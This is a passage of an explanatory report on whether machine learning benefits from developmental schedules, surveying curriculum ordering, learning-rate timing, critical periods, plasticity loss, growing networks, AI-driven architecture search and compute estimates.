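Sorting the text made no useful difference with the better of the two standard learning-rate schedules, but it added about one point with a constant rate and averaging. The best combination used sorted text, averaging, and a learning rate that fell to about a third of its peak. It beat random order with a standard schedule by 1.64 points. Earlier researchers could easily have missed this benefit because they tested sorted text with learning rates that suited shuffled text.

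Developers already apply a version of this idea when they train large language models in coarse stages. Luo and colleagues list OLMo 2, Phi-4 and LongCat-Flash among the open models whose second stage consists mainly of high-quality text. Elgaar and Amiri note that Llama 3 changed its mixture during training and that Olmo 3 has a further stage for long documents. The reasoning is that good text is scarce and models partly forget what they are trained on early, so the best material should come late. This order is almost the opposite of childhood, when parents adapt their speech most carefully at the beginning.

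Whether it helps to put the best data last depends on the learning rate. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes more than 250 training runs with models of 630 million and 3 billion weights. The smaller model was trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed share of mathematics. The researchers varied when the mathematics appeared. If the learning rate fell throughout this second part, the model learned the mathematics better when it came earlier, mixed with web text. If the rate stayed constant, the model did better when the mathematics came at the end by itself. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics began and lowering it only during the last 10% to 40% of the period that included mathematics.

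Other training runs also show that the timing of training text and the learning rate have to fit each other. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), adding more carefully chosen text in the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling all along. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested the same high-quality text in different tenths of a training run. The best position was where the finished model still predicted the original training text best, which could be well before the end. The researchers forecast this position to improve a model with 3.9 billion weights trained on 900 billion tokens. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for learning rates that fall to zero, because the finished model retains text from slightly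 before the end better than the very last text.

So the order of training text can matter in large models, mostly because it determines how strongly each text changes the weights and how much the model later forgets. Engineers found these schedules by trying many combinations, and the schedules do not resemble a child's. The gains are modest, usually one or two points on broad tests.

### When easy problems lead to hard ones

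Starting with easy material has a better chance of helping on tasks with clear levels of difficulty. In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, Ding and Ye (2026) gave extra training to a language model of 1.5 billion weights on three such tasks. They compared an easy-to-hard order, a random order, and an easy-to-hard order in which random examples replaced half of each stage. They also tried an adaptive schedule that kept adjusting the mixture. The table gives the share of correct answers:

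| Task | Easy to hard | Half random | Random | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% | 23.1% |
| Mathematics problems | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 42.8% |
| Programming | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 61.9% |

Ding and Ye explain the differences by how much practice at one level helps with another. They compare the slopes that the two levels produce:

relative transfer from hard to easy = (easy slopes · hard slopes) ÷ (easy slopes · easy slopes)

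The dot means multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding up the results. Suppose a small training step on easy problems would reduce the error on easy problems by 0.10, while a similar step on hard problems would reduce that same error by 0.08. The relative transfer is then 0.8. A negative value would mean that practising hard problems makes the model worse at easy ones.

Transfer from hard to easy puzzles was strong for Sudoku, so the model could stop training on easy puzzles and still solve them. Transfer was much weaker for mathematics and programming, where the model needed to keep revisiting easier problems. The adaptive schedule used measurements of this transfer to decide what to revisit, and it did best on all three tasks. A fixed order from easy to hard therefore only roughly matches what a learner needs next.

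A better measure of difficulty can also make a fixed order work. *Level Up* (Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) ranks a series of models from weakest to strongest and uses them to grade school mathematics problems. A problem belongs to level three, for instance, if the third model and all stronger ones solve it but the weaker ones do not. Training a small model on these problems from easy to hard worked better than using random order, reverse order, or an order based on the length of the problem or the number of steps in its solution. As with Schoenegger and colleagues' method, the useful order came from other models' performance rather than a theory of child development.

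### Skills that appear in order without a curriculum

Language models go through something like stages even when nobody orders their training text. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models with 410 million to 13 billion weights on 91 short tasks, using copies saved at different points in the first trillion tokens of training. They recorded when each model first reached a fixed score on each task, such as 80% correct, and compared the order in which different models acquired the skills.

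The models learned skills in very similar orders. The average correlation across 45 pairs of models was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. Even two models trained on very different mixtures, one mostly natural language and the other with much more computer code, had a correlation of 0.87. Copying and working out what simple pronouns refer to came first, followed by capitalizing letters, then changing the forms of words, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Arithmetic with several steps was among the last.

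Liu and colleagues' implicit curriculum hypothesis is that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations built from them. To test whether simple skills come first, they included tasks that combine two others. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires adding the ending and using capitals. The results showed a strong tendency toward the predicted order. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task came no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it came before one part, and in three it came before both. All three of these cases involved finding the first letter of a word, which may be harder for a model than it looks because models process text as tokens rather than letters.

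The agreement also depends on using a fixed pass mark. The orders agreed much less when the researchers instead measured when each model reached a certain share of its own best score. The fixed mark is the more sensible choice, because a weak model can reach most of its own best score early without being able to do the task. But tasks that a model never passed all tie for last place, so some of the agreement may only mean that the same tasks are too hard for most of these models. All the models are also transformers trained largely on English text, so a very different learner might follow another order.

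Elgaar and Amiri's experiment suggests that the phases of training are hard to change by reordering the text. They used measurements of the weights to divide the training of their smallest models into five phases. Models trained on the text in different orders went through the same phases and differed mainly in how long they spent in each.

This helps explain why hand-made curricula add so little. Gradient descent first learns whatever reduces the error quickly, so it learns simple patterns early even from mixed text. Putting simple text first mostly reproduces that order, and it delays the harder text. The parity puzzle is different because it has no simple patterns to learn first.

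Language models do not mature, and although their learning rates change, that would not make them learn copying before arithmetic. Their stages must come from the data, the tasks and the way gradient descent learns, much as the order of language stages in adopted children came mostly from the learning problem. A fixed sequence of stages in children is therefore weak evidence for a maturation clock. Better evidence would be an ability that arrives late despite plenty of experience, as when babies born early took extra months to tune in to the sounds of their own language.

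## Learning windows and growing networks

Ordering the training data changes what a learner receives, but a child's brain also changes how it learns. Engineers have imitated this by lowering learning rates during training, connecting parts of a network in stages, and adding units. Some networks develop something like a critical period even when no one reduces their plasticity, so the closing of a learning window might help a learner or might only be a side effect of learning.

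### Lasting damage from early blur

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto imitated a cataract in image networks. They shrank 32-by-32-pixel photographs to 8 by 8 and enlarged them again, which removed the fine detail. Each network learned to name objects in these blurred pictures for a set number of epochs, then trained on sharp ones for 160 more. Every network therefore had the same amount of sharp training, however long it had trained on blurred pictures.

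If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and it made up to three times as many errors as a network trained only on sharp pictures. Forty epochs of blur did the most damage around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or no harm late in training. Kittens with one eye closed for 10 to 12 days show a similar pattern.

A falling learning rate cannot fully explain this, because the critical period also appeared when the rate stayed constant, although the period lasted longer. In the main experiment, the rate fell by 3% each epoch, to 16% of its starting value after 60 epochs, so the sharp pictures arrived when they could change the weights least.

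The content of the network's early training data mattered more than how unusual it was. Early training on upside-down pictures or scrambled labels did no lasting harm, and random noise did less damage than blur. Achille and colleagues reason that a network learns nothing about pictures from noise but learns from blur that they have no fine detail. Similarly, raising animals in darkness can do less damage than raising them with poor vision.

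The researchers also measured how strongly the network's answers depended on its weights, known as the Fisher information. It rose steeply early in training, then fell while accuracy continued to improve, and the network was most vulnerable to blur around the peak. After a long period of blur, the middle layers, which normally contribute most to the network's answers, stayed underdeveloped. Achille and colleagues compare the rise and fall to the growth and pruning of synapses, though no connection in the network appeared or disappeared. They suggest, though nobody has tested it, that a brain may prune connections because its way of organising information has already settled.

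These results seem to contradict the vision experiments in which early blur helped, and Raj and Gandhi dispute that the harm lasts. The tests may explain part of the difference, since Achille and colleagues tested their networks on sharp pictures, while much of the benefit in other studies appeared on blurred or altered ones. Their blur was also severe and, unlike an infant's, did not fade gradually.

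### Competition between pathways

Networks with two inputs can develop something like a lazy eye. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes networks that received one sharp input and one blurred input early in training. Even after both inputs became sharp, units responded mainly to the one that had been sharp from the start. The damage was greater in deeper networks.

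To find the cause, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, removed almost everything that could complicate the picture. Units in a linear network only multiply and add. The researchers gave the network two pathways and summed their outputs. A pathway's strength for a given feature is the product of its weights for that feature. If all the layers in a pathway have equal weights, the equations give:

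growth in strength = learning speed × depth × strength^(2 − 2/depth) × remaining error

Suppose one pathway has a strength of 0.5 and the other 0.01. With one layer, the exponent is zero and both grow equally fast. With two layers, the stronger pathway grows 50 times as fast, and with four layers about 350 times as fast. Both pathways learn from the same remaining error, so once the stronger one has learned a feature, no error from that feature is left to train the other. Blocking one pathway early lets the other become stronger first.

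In a simulation with four layers per pathway, when one pathway was blocked for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every feature. The same blockage starting at epoch 400 affected only features the network had not yet learned, and starting at epoch 750 it had no effect. The model also reproduced the result of a classic animal experiment, in which a closed eye took over only the part of the visual field where the open eye's retina was damaged.

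The blocked pathway never caught up, but the network as a whole still gave the right answers. A weak pathway matters only if the learner later needs it, for example because the other pathway fails.

A second experiment did find a loss of ability. Kleinman and colleagues trained networks to fill in missing numbers in two tables of 10,000 entries each, the first built from ten underlying patterns and the second from five. With 2,000 known entries, training first on the more complicated table made a three-layer network worse at the simpler one. With 3,000 or 4,000 it did no harm, and neither did starting with a table simpler than the final one. The network kept what it had learned earlier when the later data were too few to rule it out.

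Depth, competition and limited data can therefore produce a critical period without a maturation clock. There is still evidence for such a clock in the brain, because the transplanted inhibitory cells reopened plasticity in adult mice when the cells reached a particular age, which competition between pathways cannot explain.

### A second language

If learning always made later learning harder, a model that had thoroughly learned one language should struggle with a second. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, using two types of model with about 130 million weights each. The models learned English and either German or Finnish, from 600 million tokens of each language. Some received both languages from the start, while others began English only after six passes through the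 German or Finnish text.

People usually learn a second language better if they start early. The models learned English at least as well when it came second, even after 48 passes through the first language. But once training on the first language stopped, they forgot almost all of it, whereas adults who emigrate rarely forget their native language entirely.

The researchers then reduced plasticity deliberately, using a method called elastic weight consolidation. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for the first language:

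total loss = loss on new language + λ × sum of [importance × (new weight − old weight)²]

With λ at 20, moving a weight of importance 5 by 0.1 adds 1 to the loss, while moving one of importance 0.05 by the same amount adds only 0.01. The models now kept much of their first language but learned English considerably worse, even with longer training. Both human-like effects appeared together partly because the researchers chose λ to make the models about equally good at both languages. But Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, found that the penalty barely changed the internal activity of a tiny two-layer model.

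Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that critical periods are not an inevitable result of successful learning. They regard this as only weak evidence that biology causes the human critical period, since people and language models differ in many ways. They also did not simulate learning a first language late, which would require training a model on something other than language first. Their experiments therefore leave out the strongest human evidence for a critical period, which comes from deaf children who get their first accessible language late.

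The results for blur and language are compatible, because much of what a model learns from a first language is useful for the second, while a model trained on blurred pictures learns to ignore detail it will need later. Constantinescu and colleagues also suggest that their models had enough spare capacity to avoid the rigidity found in the tiny networks of earlier studies.

### Lowering plasticity on a schedule

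A learning window that closes might protect useful early learning. *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha, 2025) tested this by training networks on blurred photographs for 50 epochs and then on sharp ones for another 50. In a second experiment, grey pictures came before coloured ones. The learning rate either stayed constant or fell to a tenth or a hundredth of its starting value halfway through.

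The fall in the learning rate helped networks retain their ability to recognise the blurred or grey pictures, but by six percentage points at most, and by less in a second architecture. Networks trained on one kind of picture throughout also improved, so part of the gain came from the general benefit of lowering the learning rate late in training. Still, some effect of the early phase lasted in the colour experiment, where 86 of the 96 first-layer filters stayed less sensitive to colour when the rate fell than when it stayed constant.

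Lowering the learning rate earlier, later or more gradually made no notable difference. A rule that lowered it whenever the network stopped improving gave similar results to a fixed schedule. Copying the brain's timing would therefore have had no advantage here over adjusting the rate to the network's progress.

The first layers also settled sooner than later ones, even at a constant learning rate. Early sensory areas of the brain lose plasticity first too, so this part of the developmental sequence could arise without a separate timer for each region.

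The experiment lowered one rate for the whole network, which only roughly imitates windows that close region by region. Vogelsang and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Delrocq and colleagues in which closing each layer's window in turn improved the quality and stability of what the model learned. That model used a more brain-like learning rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. Stable early layers may matter more for such a rule than for ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts all the layers to suit one another.

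### Networks that stop learning

Forgetting old material is different from losing the ability to learn new material, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this loss by giving an image network 2,000 small tasks in a row. In each task, the network learned to tell two categories apart using 1,200 pictures, and the researchers then tested it on 200 new ones.

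Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about what a simple linear network achieves. The tasks came in random order, so they were not getting harder. High learning rates gave the best results on the first two tasks, but accuracy then declined early. With lower rates, it rose for a while before falling. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards.

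Their remedy, continual backpropagation, gives a small fraction of the least useful units new random weights after each example, so the network always has some units that have not yet specialised. In the image tests, the network seemed able to keep learning indefinitely. Discouraging large weights also helped. Two popular techniques, the Adam optimiser and randomly switching off units during training, made the problem worse.

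Larger models may only postpone the loss. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens, became worse at learning Vietnamese after long training on several languages. The decline came later in larger models, but doubling the size less than doubled the delay. The loss also appeared when the mixture of languages never changed, so sudden switches between tasks are not the only cause. Constantinescu and colleagues' models may have avoided it because they had to learn only two languages.

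*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that after very long initial training, changes to a model's weights did more damage to what it had already learned, especially if the new task differed greatly from the original training. A model can therefore become harder to teach either because its weights no longer adapt well or because adapting them damages what it learned before.

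### Connecting pathways in stages

A visual model from Randall O'Reilly's laboratory, which Byrnes raised in his debate with Kirchner, gives a more specific reason for learning in stages. *Deep Predictive Learning* (O'Reilly, Wyatte and Rohrlich, 2017) describes the model, a network that is shown short films of moving objects and predicts what will appear a tenth of a second later. Its "where" pathway handles position, its "what" pathway handles identity, and a third combines them.

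A prediction can be wrong about which object appears, where it appears, or both. The researchers first trained the "where" pathway to predict position with the rest of the network switched off, which took about five hours of simulated time. Most of the remaining error then concerned the objects themselves, so the "what" pathway had a clearer signal to learn from.

Without this first stage, the network still learned, but it was significantly worse at representing objects, mainly ones it had not trained on. Byrnes described a stronger effect, with the model learning nothing without this stage. Most results came from single runs because each run took 12 hours on 64 processors, but the researchers repeated several key conditions and got consistent results.

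Training the lower visual layers first and adding higher ones later made object representations worse, so the helpful order was not simply from the senses inward. However, delaying feedback from the highest "what" layer to lower layers let predictions improve sooner.

The same laboratory kept the first stage in a later model, which learned from 156 three-dimensional objects. *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (O'Reilly, Russin and colleagues, 2020) calls it "essential" for the "where" pathway to learn first. Training the layers one at a time, from the senses upward, did not work in this model either.

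Other predictive models do not necessarily need to train a "where" pathway first. Aw and colleagues' zero-shot world model learned about movement and objects without this stage. Its training task already separated what things look like from how they move. A suitable training task can therefore do a similar job to the staging that was useful in O'Reilly's models.

### Adding units during training

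Growth changes the architecture itself. In 1989 Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere introduced cascade-correlation, which starts with almost no network and adds one unit at a time:

1. Connect the inputs directly to the outputs and train these weights until the error stops falling.
2. Create several candidate units that receive every input and the output of every unit added so far. They do not yet affect the answer.
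3. Train each candidate's incoming weights so that its activity rises and falls with the remaining error as closely as possible, in either direction.
4. Add the best candidate, freeze its incoming weights and discard the others.
5. Retrain the weights leading to the outputs, and repeat from step 2 until the error is small enough.

A small example is a network that must answer 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With no hidden units, meaning units between the inputs and outputs, the best it can do is answer 0.5 every time:

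| Inputs | Correct answer | First answer | Error | Candidate's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

For one output, the score for a candidate is:

score = size of the sum of [(candidate's output − its average) × (error − average error)]

The candidate in the table scores 0.5, while one that copied the first input would score zero. Once the network adds the better candidate, it can solve the problem exactly by adding the two inputs and subtracting twice the new unit's output.

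Cascade-correlation grows a network by adding units. Each new unit learns its incoming weights once and then keeps them, so its learning window closes and later units have a stable base to build on. Vogelsang and colleagues note that psychologists have used such networks to reproduce aspects of children's cognitive development.

In 1997 the neuroscientists Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski argued that growth gives a learner an advantage in principle. A small fixed network may be unable to represent the right answer, while a large one can represent so many answers that limited data may not single out the right one. Finding the best weights for a fixed network can also take impractically long in the worst case. A growing network can start small and add capacity where its errors show a need. In their view, the cortex does this as activity makes its neurons grow branches and connections, so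 experience helps determine what ideas a child can have.

The main objection is that engineers successfully train very large fixed networks. Setting some of a large network's weights to zero can make it equivalent to any smaller part of itself, so a network that grows can't represent anything that a fixed network of the same final design can't. Growth could still make a good answer easier to find. But the worst cases for gradient descent are rare in ordinary data, and it handles language and images well despite its trouble with puzzles such as parity.

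Networks of fixed size can also become more complex as they learn. In Kleinman and colleagues' deep linear networks, training from small starting weights picked up the strongest patterns first and weaker ones later, and tended towards solutions with few patterns. This gradual increase in complexity is much of what Quartz and Sejnowski wanted from growing networks. The mathematics covers only linear networks, but it shows that a network can start with simple solutions even if it is full-sized from the beginning.

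The brain's development isn't pure growth either, since it includes so much pruning. For an engineer, the clearest remaining advantage of growing a network is that it saves computation. A network that spent half its training steps at half its final size would need about a quarter less computation than one trained at full size throughout, provided it learned equally well.

### Circuits from simulated development

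An engineer can also simulate how a brain grows its wiring and then train the resulting network, instead of adding units during learning. Zhou (2026), in *Structure as Computation*, started with one simulated stem cell and let it divide for 60 steps. Rules inferred from the activity of 15 genes in developing mouse cells determined which cells became neurons, and nearby neurons connected if their gene activity was similar. The process produced 5,000 cells but only 85 mature neurons.

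Zhou fixed the connections among these neurons and trained only the weights leading into and out of the circuit. The circuit recognised 92% of handwritten digits after one pass through the data and 97% after ten. On the small colour photographs that Achille and colleagues had used, it reached 41% after one pass and eventually about 50%. Guessing would give 10%.

These results do not show that the simulated development helped. For the digits, the trained input layer alone had 66,640 weights, and signals could also reach the output without passing through the connections Zhou had grown. Even a network with no hidden units can get about 90% of these digits right. Zhou says random wiring of the same density learned more slowly, but gives no accuracy figures for it after training. The reported 200,400 connections are also puzzling, because 85 neurons form only 7,225 ordered pairs, even counting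 each neuron paired with itself.

A better test would compare many grown circuits with many random ones of equal size, with and without the middle connections. Even that would test only the architecture that development produces, because this circuit stopped growing before it received any images.

### Benefits and costs

The studies of deprived children and animals could not show whether closing a learning window protects old skills. Constantinescu and colleagues' unrestricted models are a better test, at least for language, because the models trained normally and stayed plastic. These models learned the new language well but lost the old one, so a learner that stays fully plastic needs some protection for what it already knows.

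When the researchers kept mixing the first language into the later training, the models retained it completely, even without a penalty on changing weights to reduce plasticity. The mixing made English somewhat worse in one type of model and better in the other. An engineer can use this method if they have kept the old data.

| Effect | Benefit or cost | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting harm from early blur | Cost | Avoid long, severe blur; in linear networks, more later data removed a similar harm |
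| Old knowledge survives reduced plasticity | Benefit, but new learning suffers | Keep practising the old material |
| Learning rate falls during training | Small benefit | None needed, since engineers already do this |
| Network gradually stops learning | Cost | Renew little-used units |
| "Where" pathway learns before "what" | Benefit in one laboratory's models | A training task that separates the two problems |
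| Network grows as it learns | Possible saving in computation | Train a large fixed network |

Closing a learning window makes most sense for a learner that cannot revisit its early experience. A child can't relive the first year of life to keep its visual cortex in practice, so it may be safer for that cortex to stop changing. A machine has less need of this if it can store its early data and train on them again. If it must learn for years without keeping those data, it will need something closer to the brain's solution of limiting later change, though it could protect individual weights according to their importance instead of their age.

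## What trial and error over architectures has produced

Engineers designed most of the schedules and growing networks in the previous section by hand. An architecture search automates part of that work by trying many designs and keeping the best. If such a search could find everything that general intelligence needs, nobody would have to copy the brain's timing.

### How a search works

The designs that a program can choose from make up its search space. This could be every network with three to eight layers and one of four kinds of unit. The program also needs a score, usually the accuracy of each design after a short training run, and a search rule for deciding what to try next. The simplest rule picks at random, while an evolutionary rule makes small changes to the best designs so far. The cost is roughly:

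cost of search = number of designs × cost of training one design

To save computing time, researchers usually score small networks after brief training and hope that the ranking will hold for larger networks and longer training. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) trained 20 designs for five minutes and again for two hours. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A quick test can therefore identify a large improvement, but it often ranks similar designs in the wrong order.

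In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained 12,800 small image networks to find one good design. Over the next three years, other researchers tried evolutionary methods, and some greatly reduced the computation needed by letting candidate networks share weights. People still defined the search space, so a program could choose the number of layers or the size of a filter, but it could not invent a new kind of layer. Picking designs at random from the same space was often hard to beat, which suggests that much of the success came from how people had defined the space.

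Language models have loosened this limit because they can write the code for a design. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model writes a first design and a set of variations on it, and a conventional search then explores that set. Other systems work without such a set.

### ASI-Arch

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe a system called ASI-Arch that looked for better forms of linear attention. A standard transformer compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this work. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size instead, so the work only doubles. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a human design of this kind, and repeated a cycle:

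1. A language model reads the results of earlier designs and short summaries of human research, then writes the code for a new design.
2. The system trains a network of this design with 20 million weights on one billion tokens.
3. It scores the design by averaging the improvement in loss, the improvement on a set of tests, and another language model's rating of the design's novelty, simplicity and efficiency.
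4. It keeps a pool of the 50 best designs and picks one of the top ten as the parent of the next.

After 1,773 of these experiments, 1,350 designs had beaten DeltaNet. The researchers retrained about 150 of them with 340 million weights, and 105 did better than existing designs under the same conditions. They then trained five with 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.0% across 14 tests, against 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison.

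Most of this one-point gain came from the eight tests that had guided the search, where the best design led DeltaNet by 1.5 points. On six new tests it led by only a quarter of a point, so the search seems to have fitted its designs partly to its own score. The search also relied heavily on earlier human research, which supplied about half of the ideas in its designs.

### Searches in 2026

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 16 AI agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each had a profile of a different scientific field, such as adaptive filtering or streaming algorithms. In each round, one agent proposed a design, two others reviewed it, and another wrote the code. The team trained 63 designs with about 150 million weights. The winning design adds a second, simpler memory to an existing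 design and updates that memory before the main one.

With 1.3 billion weights and equal computing power, the winning design beat three existing designs in every category of test, sometimes narrowly. It answered 54.5% of common-sense questions correctly, compared with 53.9% for the best of the others. On questions about real documents, the scores were 33.4% and 33.2%.

The results of this search depended heavily on how the team scored designs. Part of the score came from a quick test of finding information in a long text, on which the winner scored 50% and the starting design 29%. On the full test, they scored 30% and 26%. Another search, which rewarded only better next-word prediction, produced a design that was worse at common sense and at finding information. Choosing how to score designs would be harder in a search for general intelligence.

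In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) left a single agent to run about 100 experiments over ten weeks. Accuracy on a standard set of small photographs rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. The first idea the agent kept, adding a component that ordinary transformers already have, accounted for about 80% of the gain. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, 18 further ideas raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%, and the improved network was also bigger. Some training settings that had helped with the small photographs made results worse when the agent moved to a larger network and a harder set of pictures.

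Large gains can therefore mean little if the starting point was weak. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) reports that accuracy on the same small photographs rose from 18.9% to 94.1%. But random guessing gets 10%, and networks designed by people had scored above 94% years earlier.

Wijaya's experiment measured how much of the gain came from the architecture. One agent could change anything about a small language model, while another could change only settings such as the learning rate. On English text, the architecture accounted for 81% of the improvement. On strings of letters that describe molecules, the agent restricted to settings did better, probably because the agent with more freedom spent many of its roughly 100 attempts on changes that did not help. The best designs differed between English, molecules and proteins, mostly because each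 search had taken a different path. Nearly every change that helped with one of the three also worked on the other two.

| Search | Experiments | Weights during the search | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 1,773 | 20 million | 1 point above DeltaNet on 14 tests, at 1.3 billion weights |
| Liu and colleagues | 63 | 150 million | Ahead of three existing designs in every category, at 1.3 billion weights |
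| Safdar and Saadeldin | About 100 | 2 to 27 million | 27 points on small photographs, 0.26 on ImageNet |
| Wijaya | 3,106 | 8.6 million | Prediction error on English text 2.6% lower |

These searches improved known kinds of network, but none produced a new kind of ability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that all current frontier models still use the transformer, which people designed in 2017.

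The better evidence for trial and error is human research as a whole. For decades, thousands of engineers have tried designs, training data and learning rates and kept what worked, which is close to what Turing proposed. That process produced today's language models, and AI agents now do a growing part of it. Anthropic describes a project in which its agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People still chose the problem and how to score the results, and the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

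### The cost of a lifetime and of evolution

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes discusses an estimate by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra of how much computing a brain does while growing up. It assumes that a machine would need about 10^15 operations a second to match a brain, and that growing up takes 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds:

10^15 operations a second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

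The first number could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. Cotra's usual figure for all of evolution is 10^41 operations, which adds up the activity of every nervous system on Earth, about 10^25 operations a second, over roughly a billion years. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. The largest training runs of 2026 have probably used more, but developers rarely publish the figures.

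As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per weight per token. By that rule, ASI-Arch's 1,773 small training runs used about 2 × 10^20 operations in total.

| Computation | Operations | In human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch's small training runs | 2 × 10^20 | 1/5,000 |
| One human lifetime to age 30 | 10^24 | 1 |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 100,000 trillion |

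Cotra gave the lifetime estimate only 5% of the weight in her forecast. One reason was that 10^24 operations cost only about $10 million in 2019, which many companies could have afforded, yet none had built a transformative AI. Byrnes replied that nobody could have built one, because the brain's learning algorithm was still unknown. Cotra also multiplied the estimate by about 1,000, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Byrnes thinks this counts the inefficiency twice, since the figure of 10^15 already describes a computer doing the brain's work. He expects a direct program to need less computation than a simulation of neurons. For example, one line of code that calculates a wave could replace a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm.

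Developers have since passed 10^24 operations hundreds of times over, and their models still need far more text than a child. So a shortage of computing power doesn't explain why today's methods learn less efficiently than children. The estimate doesn't show whether the missing ingredient is a better algorithm, as Byrnes thinks, or includes a developmental schedule.

Nobody could repeat evolution by brute force, since the estimated 10^41 operations are 200 trillion times what it took to train Grok 4, but engineers would not have to. Evolution could test changes only over the lifetimes of animals, and most of the nervous systems in the estimate belonged to creatures like worms. Engineers start with networks that already learn well and use gradient descent to calculate how to adjust every weight.

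A search at human scale could not be very wide, though. If each of the 1,773 candidates in a search like ASI-Arch's used a human lifetime's computation, the search would need about 1.8 × 10^27 operations, three to four times as many as training Grok 4 took. The largest companies might be able to afford that, but a search of a million candidates would need as much computation as training 2,000 Grok 4s.

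### Evolution as evidence for search

Some people argue that evolution shows that trial and error can produce general intelligence:

1. Evolution works by trial and error, without understanding or foresight.
2. It produced human intelligence.
3. Engineers can search in a similar way, with the advantage of understanding some of what they are doing.
4. A search by engineers should therefore be able to produce human-like intelligence too.

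Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a difficulty with the second premise in 2012. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved, so they always find that it did evolve on their own planet, however unlikely that was. Suppose that only one in a billion planets with life ever produces intelligent beings. Those beings would see a search that succeeded after 10^41 operations, but the expected number of operations per success, counting the planets where evolution failed, would be 10^50.

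Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a weaker, probabilistic version of the argument survives. Part of their evidence was that some abilities evolved more than once. Crows and octopuses solve problems well, although their last common ancestor with humans had a much simpler brain. This selection effect cannot explain the octopus's intelligence, because people would exist to ask the question whether or not octopuses were clever. But octopuses provide evidence only about the steps up to problem-solving, and the later steps to language and science happened just once.

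Byrnes accepts that evolution found an intelligent design but doubts that engineers will find one in the same way. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he argues that automated search is best for programs that need little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as the finished weights of an image network. A learning algorithm can take weeks to run but works by fairly simple principles, so he expects people to design it, just as they designed aircraft without simulating the evolution of birds. He compares the genome to the code that engineers write and a lifetime of learning to a training run, which puts engineers in the role that evolution had. He has no objection to architecture search, which he sees as adjusting the settings of a human design.

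Later work has weakened one of Byrnes's supporting points, that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm. In 2025 Oh and colleagues reported in *Nature* that an automated search had found a rule for learning from rewards that beat human-designed rules on tests not used in the search. AI agents also blur the distinction between search and engineering. Agents like those of Liu and colleagues read earlier work, write code that people can understand and explain why a change should help, which is much of what Byrnes means by engineering.

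Another weakness of the analogy matters more for developmental timing. Evolution searched over genomes rather than finished brains, and each genome had to build a brain through development. Evolution's success is therefore better evidence for searching over developmental programs than for searching over fixed designs. But it does not show that intelligence needs development. Animals grow from a single cell, so evolution never tested a brain that had not developed.

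### What machines without a childhood can do

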